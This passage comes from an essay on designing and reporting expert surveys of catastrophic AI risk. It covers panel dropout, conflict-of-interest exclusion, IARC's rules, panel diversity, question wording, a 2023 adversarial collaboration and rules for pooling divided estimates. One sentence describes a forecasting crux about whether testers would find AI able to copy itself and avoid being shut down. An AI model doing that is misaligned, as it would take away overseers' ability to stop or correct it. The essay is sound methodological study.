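- For any other objection, it provides a text box.

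The organisers should report the result together with the number of experts who still refuse to answer. If ten of 50 experts reject the question and the other 40 give a median of 5%, the organisers should report both facts. Writing only that "the median expert gave 5%" would be misleading.

An option to skip the question may also attract people who could have given an estimate. Organisers can test for this by showing the option to a random half of the respondents. If the median estimate is 5% in that half and 3% in the other, the option has probably drawn away people who would have given low estimates.

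### Panellists who leave between rounds

A Delphi study can lose people after they have given an estimate. The MIT study ran one round a month from September to November 2025, and 58 of its 272 experts (21%) did not complete all three. Some were presumably busy, but later rounds also show panellists how far their estimates are from everyone else's, which could discourage those in a small minority.

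If dissenters leave more often than other experts, a panel can appear to reach agreement without anybody changing their mind. For ratings of vulnerability and responsibility, Saeri and colleagues defined consensus as at least 90% of answers falling within one point of the median and more than 60% matching it. Suppose 88 of 100 experts are within one point, just short of the first threshold. Then 21 people leave, including five of the 12 dissenters. Of the 79 who remain, 72 are within one point, or 91%. If the organisers count only those who stayed, and more than 60% of them match the median, they can now report a consensus.

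The MIT team may have avoided this problem. Its sample size for each risk matches the number of experts, out of all 272, who claimed the relevant expertise, which suggests that it kept the ratings of people who left early. Organisers can also compare the first-round answers of people who left with those of people who stayed. A clear difference would mean that the final round overstates agreement. A one-line email asking each person why they stopped would help to show who lacked time and who left in protest.

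### What excluding a biased group costs

When organisers bar people for a conflict of interest, the panel loses those people's knowledge as well as their bias. Suppose 20 experts estimate a risk, and the panel's figure is the mean of their estimates. Each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Five of the experts work for AI companies, which adds the same bias of b points to each of their estimates.

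The usual measure of accuracy is the mean squared error, the average squared distance from the truth, which equals the squared bias plus the variance. If all 20 stay, the five shift the mean by b/4 and the variance is 100/20, so the error is (b/4)² + 5. Without the five, there is no bias and the error is just the variance, which rises to 100/15, or about 6.67. Excluding them therefore reduces the error only if (b/4)² is greater than 1.67, which means a bias b of more than about 5.2 points.

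Organisers would struggle to detect a bias of that size. The difference between the average of the five and that of the other 15 has a standard error of 5.2 points, so a bias just large enough to justify exclusion would be no larger than ordinary noise. Even a much larger difference could mean that the five know something the others don't.

Experts rarely err independently, because they read the same papers and talk to the same colleagues. If every pair of errors among n experts has correlation ρ, the variance of the mean error is 100 × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n. The table shows two ways a correlation of 0.5 could arise.

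| How the errors are related | Error if all 20 stay and b is 0 | Error without the five | Exclusion helps if b is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 5 | 6.67 | 5.2 points |
| Correlated across the whole panel | 52.5 | 53.3 | 3.7 points |
| Correlated within each group but not between them | 33.75 | 53.3 | 17.7 points |

When everyone on the panel shares the same sources of error, losing the five company employees makes the result only slightly less accurate, so a smaller bias justifies excluding them. Most of the error remains either way, so organisers would gain more from finding people who think differently. If the employees and the other 15 experts make separate mistakes, each group partly cancels the other's errors, and excluding the employees is worthwhile only if their bias is very large. The two groups' mistakes could easily differ in this way if the other 15 all come from the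 same few research centres.

Organisers can also give the five less weight. With independent errors and a bias of 5.2 points, counting each as a little under half a vote reduces the error from 6.67 to about 5.8. The right weight depends on b, which nobody knows, but a reduced weight is at least a compromise between counting the five fully and excluding them.

### Invited specialists at the cancer agency

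Organisers who exclude someone from the estimate can still use what that person knows. The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, does this when it classifies substances by the strength of the evidence that they cause cancer. A Working Group of scientists prepares each evaluation. IARC's *Report of the Advisory Group to Recommend an Update to the Preamble* (2019), which reviewed the agency's rules, reaffirmed that all members must be free of conflicts of interest. IARC posts their names about two months before they meet so that outsiders can point out undeclared conflicts.

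People who have valuable knowledge but a conflict of interest can attend as "invited specialists". They contribute to the discussion, but under the terms listed in IARC's *Advisory Group to Recommend an Update to the Preamble* (2018), they may not chair the meeting or write text that describes or interprets cancer data. They have no vote on the evaluation because it is the Working Group's responsibility. IARC also admits observers, who may speak only when the chair invites them to.

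The American Chemistry Council, an industry trade association, complains that IARC limits experts from outside universities and research institutes to observer status, as if their employers automatically gave them a conflict of interest. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business advocacy group, argues that IARC ignores ideological and professional conflicts and keeps its deliberations and votes secret. Both groups speak for industries that IARC's findings can harm, but the complaint about professional conflicts would apply to any panel that screens only for financial ones. IARC's revised rules partly address that complaint by having someone unconnected with a study write or review the summary of that study.

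An AI panel could reduce the secrecy by publishing the split of votes without names and letting anyone who disagrees with the result add a short statement of their reasons, which readers of the final report need as much as the panellists do. Saeri and colleagues did something similar when they showed panellists one another's written comments between rounds and published a selection.

The panel could also invite employees of AI companies as specialists who explain what their systems can do and answer questions, while the other members give the probabilities. In the example of 20 experts, suppose the five company employees brief the other 15 instead of giving probabilities themselves. If the briefing reduces the standard deviation of the others' independent errors from 10 points to 8.7, the panel of 15 is about as accurate as an unbiased panel of 20.

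However, a persuasive briefing can spread the bias. If it shifts all 15 estimates by b/4, the result is as biased as if the five had voted. Organisers should therefore collect estimates before and after the briefing, and ask anyone whose estimate changes a lot which new fact persuaded them.

### People who never got an invitation

Of the MIT panellists who named a region, only two (0.9%) came from Africa and three (1.4%) from Latin America and the Caribbean. Of those who named a type of employer, nine (4.0%) were from frontier AI companies.

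The average panellist rated the severity of only about eight of the 24 risks. If the two known African experts did the same, the average risk received less than one severity rating from Africa, though other African experts may be among the 61 people who did not name a region. Reweighting the answers, as organisers sometimes do to correct for non-response, would not help much because one or two people would then represent a whole continent.

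Such low numbers could also come from non-response. If a team invites 50 African experts and only two accept, it should ask why the others did not take part. If it invited only two, it needs to invite more. Organisers can show which happened by publishing the number of invitations for each region and type of employer.

People missing from a panel may know things its members don't. A bank investigator in Nairobi may have seen how fraud spreads through mobile payments, and an engineer at an AI company may have tested a model that outsiders will not see for months. Surveys that recruit from published papers can reach more countries, but they still have gaps. In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, 17% of respondents worked in low- and middle-income countries. China and India accounted for 60% of that group, leaving about 7% of the sample for the other 45 countries. The team also took its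 names only from papers in English.

### The argument for broader participation

Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, argue that the whole field of existential risk research draws on too narrow a set of people. Most of its centres are in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, and very rich donors provide a disproportionate share of its money. They also argue that its most influential work combines three uncommon beliefs:

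- Total utilitarianism is the view that we should maximise the total amount of wellbeing, partly by bringing more happy people into existence.
- Transhumanism values moving beyond the present limits of human biology.
- Strong longtermism holds that, in some situations at least, we may have a duty to choose whatever is best for the very distant future.

They argue that this combination is rare, citing a survey in which only 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism.

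These beliefs can affect a risk estimate by shaping the definition of the outcome. Under one early definition, a billion years of sustainable and fair human life would count as an existential catastrophe if people never developed much more advanced technology. Beliefs can also influence which dangers researchers study. Cremer and Kemp argue that the field favours dangers for which someone can imagine a complete route to extinction and gives less attention to how several smaller disasters might combine.

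They add that such judgements can spread far beyond their source, and trace one route from a survey of machine-learning researchers to the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of AI risk in *The Precipice*, and from that book's recommendations to a report for British policymakers.

Their argument is strongest for the choice of questions, because a narrow group may never ask about something that people elsewhere would consider a catastrophe. It is weaker for a clearly defined event, such as AI causing a million deaths by 2030, because panellists don't need to agree about utilitarianism to estimate its probability. Even then, people from other backgrounds may think of causes or defences that the usual experts overlook.

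### Why balance is not enough

Cremer and Kemp concede that how representative a view is does not show whether it is right. Reserving seats for astrologers would not improve a panel on asteroid impacts. If 19 out of 20 specialists reject a claim after studying the evidence, a panel with one supporter and one opponent would make the question look far more open than it is.

The same applies to critics of AI risk. Dreyfus's claim that all work in AI had failed now looks wrong, and a panel in 2012 would not have become more accurate by giving half its seats to people who agreed with him. But it would still have been useful to publish his objection, without giving it equal weight in the estimate, so that readers could compare it with what happened next.

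Someone has to decide which views are poorly supported, and a narrow group may dismiss whatever it finds unfamiliar. Organisers can reduce this danger by choosing people for what they know rather than for the answer they are likely to give. For example, an expert on electricity grids has a better claim to a place on a panel about AI-enabled cyberattacks, whether or not they expect blackouts, than someone whose only qualification is being "a sceptic" or "a doomer".

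When IARC reviewed its rules, it took another approach and sought balance in what its advisory group heard. For an online seminar in September 2018, it chose speakers from health agencies, universities, industry and campaign groups, and published their interests. It also invited written comments from the public. The advisory group's 21 experts then considered this material and drafted the recommendations. An AI panel could also hear from a wide range of people without giving all of them a vote.

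### Inviting the missing people

Before recruiting, organisers can write down the kinds of knowledge their questions require and check whether anyone on the invitation list has each kind. For a question about AI-enabled fraud, the list might need police investigators, bank staff and people from countries where most payments are made by phone. Someone outside the team should review the list, since the organisers are unlikely to notice gaps in their own knowledge.

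In the MIT study, 20% of those invited took part, and 79% of those participants finished. At those rates, organisers would need to invite about 95 people from an under-represented group to get 15 finishers. They may also need to translate the questionnaire, pay people for their time or work with a local university that invitees trust. Staff of AI companies may need their employer's permission and a guarantee that results reported for a small group won't identify them.

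Fifteen people still can't speak for a continent or an industry, and organisers shouldn't present them as if they could. But they can point out problems with the study. If organisers invite a few of them to comment on the draft questionnaire, the team can still add a risk that none of its members had considered.

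## How the make-up of the panel changes the estimate

Median estimates of the chance that AI will destroy or permanently disempower humanity range from 0.38% to about 50% across panels. The studies differed in both their respondents and their questions, and changing the wording of a question can move an estimate more than changing the panel.

### The main panels side by side

Two surveys from early 2026 produced some of the highest figures. The organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leading people in existential risk and AI safety, surveyed attendees beforehand, and 59 agreed to have their answers published. In March, Kestin and Soares polled the audience at a Harvard talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Soares co-wrote (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026). About 180 people came, and 89 answered both before and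 after the talk.

In the table, rows with the same letter cover the same outcome. "Altered" means the organisers added a condition or changed how people could answer.

| Panel | People and date | Question | Result | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | 1,321, October 2023 | Probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", with no deadline | Median 5%, mean 16.2% | A |
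| Harvard audience, before the talk | 89, March 2026 | The same, assuming AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded", with seven ranges to choose from | Median in the 40–60% range, mean 50.5% | A, altered |
| Summit attendees | 59, February 2026 | Probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100", from any cause | Median 25%, mean 34.1% | B |
| Tournament AI experts | 32, June–October 2022 | Human extinction caused by AI by 2100 | Median 3% | C |
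| Tournament superforecasters | 89, June–October 2022 | Human extinction caused by AI by 2100 | Median 0.38% | C |
| Tournament AI experts | 32, June–October 2022 | AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | Median 12% | D |
| Tournament superforecasters | 89, June–October 2022 | AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | Median 2.13% | D |
| LEAP experts | From a panel of 339 (as of 2025), May–June 2026 | As in the two rows above, assuming slow or rapid AI progress up to 2030 | Median 2% if slow, 10% if rapid | D, altered |

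AI Impacts repeated its survey in December 2024, and the median for extinction or similar rose to 10%.

The forecasting platform Metaculus offers a rough outside comparison for the extinction rows. A revised edition of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that in March 2026 the platform's mean estimate for human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 was 5%, with AI contributing about three percentage points. That is close to what the tournament's AI experts estimated and well above what its superforecasters did, but a few very high answers can pull up a mean.

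### Separating the people from the question

The tournament's experts and superforecasters answered identical questions over the same months, so the gaps between their estimates come from differences between the two groups. Their estimates differed about eightfold for extinction and nearly sixfold for the death of a tenth of humanity.

The same rows also show that the estimates change with the question, even when the respondents stay the same. The experts' median was four times as high for the death of a tenth of humanity as for extinction, and the superforecasters' was nearly six times as high. So a journalist who compares one study's estimate for "extinction" with another's for "catastrophe" can produce a gap about as large as the one between the two groups.

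The Harvard audience put the risk ten times as high as the AI researchers did, but the two surveys differed in both the people and the question. Kestin and Soares list several possible reasons for the gap, including the audience's decision to attend such a talk, the added assumption that nobody restrains AI companies, the ranges, and the two years of AI progress between the surveys. The data don't show how much each contributed.

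The answer ranges probably affected the mean. The lowest was "under 5%", which the researchers coded as 2.5%. Even if all 89 people had thought the risk was one in a million, the mean would have been 2.5%, more than six times the superforecasters' median for extinction. Offering seven ranges, five of them above 20%, may also suggest to newcomers that a sensible answer is somewhere in the middle.

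Organisers can measure the effect of wording by giving a random half of their respondents the other study's question. Suppose half the Harvard audience had answered the original AI Impacts question by writing in a number, and their median had been 35%. The added assumption and the ranges would then explain the difference between 35% and 50%, while the audience itself and the later date would explain the difference between 5% and 35%.

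The Summit figure is even harder to interpret, because the question didn't mention AI or define "disempowerment". One respondent didn't count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence. Another put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and added that such a future might not be bad. Two people with the same expectations could therefore have given very different numbers.

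The Summit's guest list also affects its estimate. The organisers acknowledge that people who work on existential risk have usually already decided that it deserves attention. One commenter objected that the invitations favoured one circle of opinion, which he guessed represented about 30% of thinking on the subject. He also objected that attendees had been sent memos, which were widely read, promoting some of the priorities they then voted for. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably completed the survey before reading the memos. Either way, the 25% is a fair summary of that circle's views, but not of the views of "AI safety leaders" in general.

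### What the LEAP figures add

The Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's experts whether AI would cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. It asked this for several deadlines and two speeds of AI progress.

| By the end of | If AI progress to 2030 is slow | If it is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

One set of experts gave medians from 0.08% to 10% for the same kind of disaster, a 125-fold range, depending only on the deadline and the assumed speed of progress. Quoting a LEAP figure without both conditions leaves out most of what determines it.

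The LEAP experts' estimate of 10% in the rapid scenario is still slightly below the 12% that the tournament's AI experts gave in 2022 without assuming rapid progress. AI advanced much faster than those experts expected, which should have raised later estimates. The most likely reason it didn't is that LEAP draws on economists, industry staff and policy researchers as well as computer scientists, while many of the tournament's experts had ties to effective altruism. But the tournament had only 32 AI experts, so the two-point difference could also be due to chance.

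*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) argues that even the survey's "slow" scenario assumes a lot of progress. In that scenario, by the end of 2030, AI can do about half of all freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher. Respondents had no slower option, which might have nudged them towards expecting fast progress. An institute researcher replied that panellists only had to pick the scenario that matched best, and that some thought the slow one had already come true.

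This dispute affects the catastrophe estimates because they depend on the scenarios. Someone who expects AI to stall has to estimate the risk in a world they consider unlikely, and that answer isn't their estimate of the actual risk.

In an early LEAP survey, the average expert expected 28% of panellists to say in 2030 that progress had been slow and 23% to say it had been rapid, which leaves 49% for a moderate scenario. These shares are forecasts of a vote rather than probabilities of the scenarios, so they can't be used to combine the risks under each scenario into one overall figure. A panellist who is certain that 30% will choose "slow" and one for whom 30% is only a best guess would both answer 30%. If the shares were probabilities, and the risk under moderate progress were between 2% and 10%, the overall chance of catastrophe by 2100 would be between about 4% and 8%. The institute first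 reported the shares as probabilities, and corrected the wording after critics pointed out the mistake.

### General pessimism

Picking people for their views on AI may also select for a broader tendency to expect catastrophe. In the 2022 tournament, the third of respondents most concerned about AI gave a 0.14% chance to another catastrophe by 2100 that seemed to have little to do with AI, compared with 0.01% among the least concerned third. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) argues that the specialists are probably too pessimistic, because superforecasters learn from their scores when they are too hopeful, while specialists get no such correction in their daily work. The specialists also had months before the final round to explain any dangers that superforecasters had missed.

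Superforecasters earn their scores on ordinary questions, where worldwide disasters never happen, so those scores wouldn't correct someone who always underestimates such disasters. Organisers can check whether a panel is pessimistic in general by adding a question about an unrelated risk, such as an asteroid impact, and comparing each group's answers.

### Five per cent or one in 15 million

The largest known effect of wording comes from the tournament organisers' experiment with the public, which asked about extinction from any cause and extinction by AI. When 912 college graduates gave the overall risk by 2100 as a percentage, their median was 5%. In the follow-up, people from the same sample answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing ten known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million).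 Their median was 1 in 15 million.

The first answer is 750,000 times as high as the second. Both surveys used the same sample, so the difference can't come from recruiting different kinds of people.

The organisers changed two things at once, the response format and the examples, so the test doesn't show which of them mattered. People who write percentages mostly stay between 1 and 99, and "1%" may simply be how they express "very unlikely". The examples could have the opposite effect, because a respondent who thinks extinction less likely than being killed by lightning has to choose a number beyond 300,000. To separate the two, organisers could randomly assign people to four versions:

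- percentages without examples
- percentages with the examples written as percentages
- "1 in X" without examples
- "1 in X" with examples

Another version could use only common events as examples, such as the lifetime risk of dying in a car accident. If the median then rose back towards 1%, the choice of examples would explain most of the earlier drop.

The test also does not show which answer is closer to the truth. A person who gives both 5% and 1 in 15 million probably has no settled estimate.

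Wording can affect experts too, at least on related questions. The discussion under the critique of LEAP cites an AI Impacts survey in which the median date for full automation differed by 69 years depending on whether the question used the word "tasks" or "occupations". The institute researcher thought respondents could reasonably treat the two as different, but few readers would expect a gap of seven decades. According to the same researcher, LEAP is now running its own tests of how framing affects answers. Until those results are available, a difference between two panels that used different formats is weak evidence that their members disagree.

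### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why. After the 2022 tournament did not get experts and superforecasters to agree, its organisers tried one with fewer people and closer contact. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes eight weeks of work in April and May 2023 by 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics.

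The organisers wanted two groups that strongly disagreed about the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The members of the concerned group were all domain experts, whom the organisers found through referrals from the wider effective altruism community and from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. Choosing the groups this way is acceptable in a study of why two camps disagree, but the even split between them was part of the design, so it can't be used to estimate how common either opinion is among experts.

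Participants read background material, wrote forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. They also looked for "cruxes", events observable by about 2030 that would most change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy of under $1 trillion a year. The table gives each group's medians.

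| | Concerned | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on the project | 31 | 80 |
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| The same, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| AI causes severe harm to humanity within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |

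The concerned group's estimate fell by five percentage points, and the sceptics' rose by 0.02 percentage points. Little of this small change came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. At the end, the concerned group's median was still 167 times the sceptics'.

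The organisers found moderate evidence against the easy explanations for the disagreement between the sceptics and the concerned group. Participants had put in between 25 and 100 hours, and each side could summarise the other's arguments well. One reader disputed the last point because the sceptics' summary left out the argument the concerned group had listed first, that many things have to go right for humanity to survive and some of them look unlikely.

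Better information about the next few years would not settle the disagreement between the sceptics and the concerned group. One of the most useful questions for narrowing it was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI can do such things as copy itself and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would be expected to reduce the gap between a typical pair of opponents' forecasts from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. As evidence, sceptics wanted demonstrations of dangerous behaviour or lethal technology, while the concerned group mostly wanted to know how research on controlling AI would turn out.

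Much of the disagreement was about timing. The thousand-year question was about severe harm, which included extinction, the loss of half the population, and a fall in human well-being to very low levels. The concerned group's median was 40%, only a third higher than the other group's 30%. The make-up of the panel therefore affects estimates of existential catastrophe by 2100 far more than estimates of severe harm over a thousand years.

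The two groups' forecasts reflected different ideas about how the world works. The sceptics started from the assumption that change is usually slow, while the concerned group started from what happened to large mammals on most continents after humans arrived, and put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps. One commenter suggested that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to rely on theory, since the historical record supports continuity by default. Another agreed that this was probably the explanation, but thought it reflected badly on those arguments that they hadn't persuaded people who were chosen for their forecasting records and had little to lose by changing their minds. Failure to persuade counts against an argument, but less when the listeners' usual methods give little weight to arguments of that kind.

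Adversarial collaborations often end without either side adopting the other's view. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that, among scholars who had taken part in one, about 34% said someone's beliefs had changed, 24% said no one's had, and 41% gave a more complicated answer, for example that each theory had evolved a little.

People without settled opinions change their estimates more easily. At the Harvard event, a 13-minute talk by Soares and a longer discussion that included counterarguments raised the audience's median from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. According to Kestin and Soares, the mean rose by 12 percentage points among people who knew little about the subject beforehand and by 3 among those who knew a great deal. It fell by 4 among the ten who called themselves experts, though only two of them changed their answer. There was no comparison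 group, and some people may have felt they ought to agree with the speaker. Still, the results suggest that a briefing can considerably shift the estimates of a panel of newcomers, whereas a panel of people with firm views will give much the same estimates after weeks of discussion as before.

### Pooling two camps

Since debate doesn't bring the two camps to agreement, the combined figure depends on how many people come from each and on the pooling rule. To see how much, suppose everyone in the concerned camp gives 20% and every sceptic gives 0.12%, which were the collaboration's final medians.

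If w is the concerned share of the panel, the mean is

20% × w + 0.12% × (1 − w).

The other common rule takes the geometric mean of the odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), which gives 0.25 for the concerned camp and about 0.0012 for the sceptics. The pooled odds are

0.25^w × 0.0012^(1 − w),

and dividing these odds by one plus the odds turns them back into a probability. With equal shares, the pooled odds are √(0.25 × 0.0012), or about 0.0173, which is a probability of 1.7%.

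| Concerned share of the panel | Mean | Geometric mean of odds | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.1% | 0.35% | 0.12% |
| 49% | 9.9% | 1.6% | 0.12% |
| 50% | 10.1% | 1.7% | 10.1% |
| 51% | 10.3% | 1.8% | 20% |
| 80% | 16.0% | 7.9% | 20% |

In this example, the median can move between 0.12% and 20% without anyone changing their mind. It stays the same until the majority changes, and then it jumps. On a panel of 100 with 51 concerned people, replacing two of them with sceptics takes the median from 20% to 0.12%. (If the panel is evenly split, any figure between the two is a median, and the usual convention is to take the midpoint.) Real panels include people whose answers fall in between, so the jump is normally smaller, but the median can still move sharply when few answers lie near the middle.

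The mean changes by about 0.2 percentage points for each person replaced on a panel of 100, but it barely depends on how sceptical the sceptics are. If they all lowered their estimate from 0.12% to 0.0012%, the mean of an evenly split panel would fall only from 10.1% to 10.0%, while its geometric mean of odds would fall from 1.7% to 0.17%.

The two rules suit different beliefs about why the estimates disagree. A reader who thinks that one camp is right, and gives each an even chance of being that camp, should put the probability of catastrophe at 10.1%, the simple average of the two camps' estimates. The geometric mean of odds makes more sense if every estimate is a noisy reading of the same evidence, with errors that multiply the odds up or down and tend to cancel. This is plausible for forecasters who share a method, but less so for camps with opposite views of how the world works.

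A single answer of exactly zero also makes the geometric mean of odds zero, whatever everyone else answers. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, which compares pooling rules on the tournament data, leaves zeros out, but this removes the most sceptical people on the panel. Replacing each zero with a small number keeps these people in, but the analyst has to choose the number. Suppose 95 people answer 3% and five answer zero. The median is 3% however the zeros are treated, but the geometric mean of odds gives 3% if the five are left out, 1.8% if each zero is replaced with one in a million, and 1.3% if each is replaced with one in a billion.

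The Forecasting Research Institute found that taking medians improved accuracy on short-term questions. This supports pooling in general, but it can't show which pooling rule is best when the panel is divided and the event has never happened.

### What a study should publish

The headline figure should come with enough detail for readers to see what it depends on. The most useful detail is each subgroup's result and size. Recruitment route, employer and profession are obvious ways to divide a panel. Organisers should choose the groups before they see the answers, because otherwise they could keep trying divisions until one happened to show a striking gap, or no gap.

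Organisers should also recalculate the estimate with each group removed in turn. The calculation below does this with Müller and Bostrom's figures for an "extremely bad" outcome from human-level AI, weighting each group's mean by the number of people who replied.

| Group removed | People left | Mean of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 170 | 17.0% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 98 | 11.9% |
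| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 127 | 16.7% |
| 100 most-cited authors | 141 | 18.9% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 144 | 19.0% |

Removing the 72 people from the conferences on general intelligence lowers the result by five points, while removing any other group changes it by no more than two. A reader who doubts that those 72 people represent AI experts can therefore see how much including them raised the result. The test doesn't show that they were wrong, and removing a group may have no effect only because the group is small.

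A study can easily report the mean, the median and the geometric mean of odds together. If the three are close, the choice of rule hardly matters. If they are 10%, 10% and 1.7%, as in the evenly split example, readers can tell from these figures alone that the panel is divided. The study should also state how it handled estimates of zero and which rule the organisers chose in advance for the headline figure.

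Readers still need the full distribution of answers. The Summit's organisers published a good summary of theirs, which shows that 25% was not a consensus. Half of the respondents gave between 14% and 50%, answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine of the 59 gave 70% or more. The spread was far wider in the 2022 tournament. According to one reader's analysis of the data, seven people put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at exactly zero, and the middle 90% of the other answers ran from roughly one in a million to 37%.

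On a chart with a linear scale, one in a thousand and one in a million both appear at the left-hand edge, so the scale should be logarithmic, with a separate bar for zeros. If the organisers of a small panel have promised anonymity, they can publish the number of answers in each range instead of every answer. Either way, the ranges need to go well below 1%, or the sceptics will look as if they agree.

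### Whether to give one figure

Some would refuse to pool the estimates of a divided panel at all. If 11 people put the risk at 20% and 11 put it at 0.12%, the average is 10.1%, which nobody on the panel believes. Using that average may lead to a policy that neither camp would choose, because the more worried camp would find it too weak and the other too burdensome. The organisers also in effect set the average themselves when they decide how many people to invite from each side.

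Officials have a practical reason to pool the estimates anyway. A ministry dividing a budget between AI, pandemics and nuclear war has to compare the risks. If the analysts supply only two separate figures, the minister may pick the convenient one, or settle on something in between without explaining how. Pooling at least requires the analysts to write down the weights, so others can object to them.

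The analysts can often avoid the choice by working backwards from the decision. *The Economics of p(doom)* similarly examines how large a risk of extinction a well-meaning planner would accept in return for faster economic growth. Suppose a safety measure is worth adopting only if the chance of catastrophe is above 3%. If the analysts use the mean, the measure is worth adopting when the concerned camp gets a weight of more than (3 − 0.12)/(20 − 0.12), or about 14%. The minister then has to decide whether there is more than one chance in seven that the concerned camp is right, which is easier to discuss than whether the risk is above 3%.

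The required weight would be 61% under the geometric mean of odds, so the analysts must also explain how they averaged the two figures. The arithmetic mean is better here because the minister is asking which camp is right and has no reason to treat the figures as noisy measurements of the same quantity.

The weight given to each camp makes no difference when a precaution is worthwhile at either camp's estimate. One of the sceptics in the 2023 collaboration wrote that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity calls for the same policy response as a 25% chance.

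For anything more expensive, a summary should give the two camps' figures first, then any pooled figure with its weights. An analyst summarising the collaboration for a minister could write: "The concerned group's median was 20% and the sceptics' was 0.12%. The mean of the two is 10% with equal weights, and ranges from 4% to 16% as the concerned group's weight rises from one-fifth to four-fifths."
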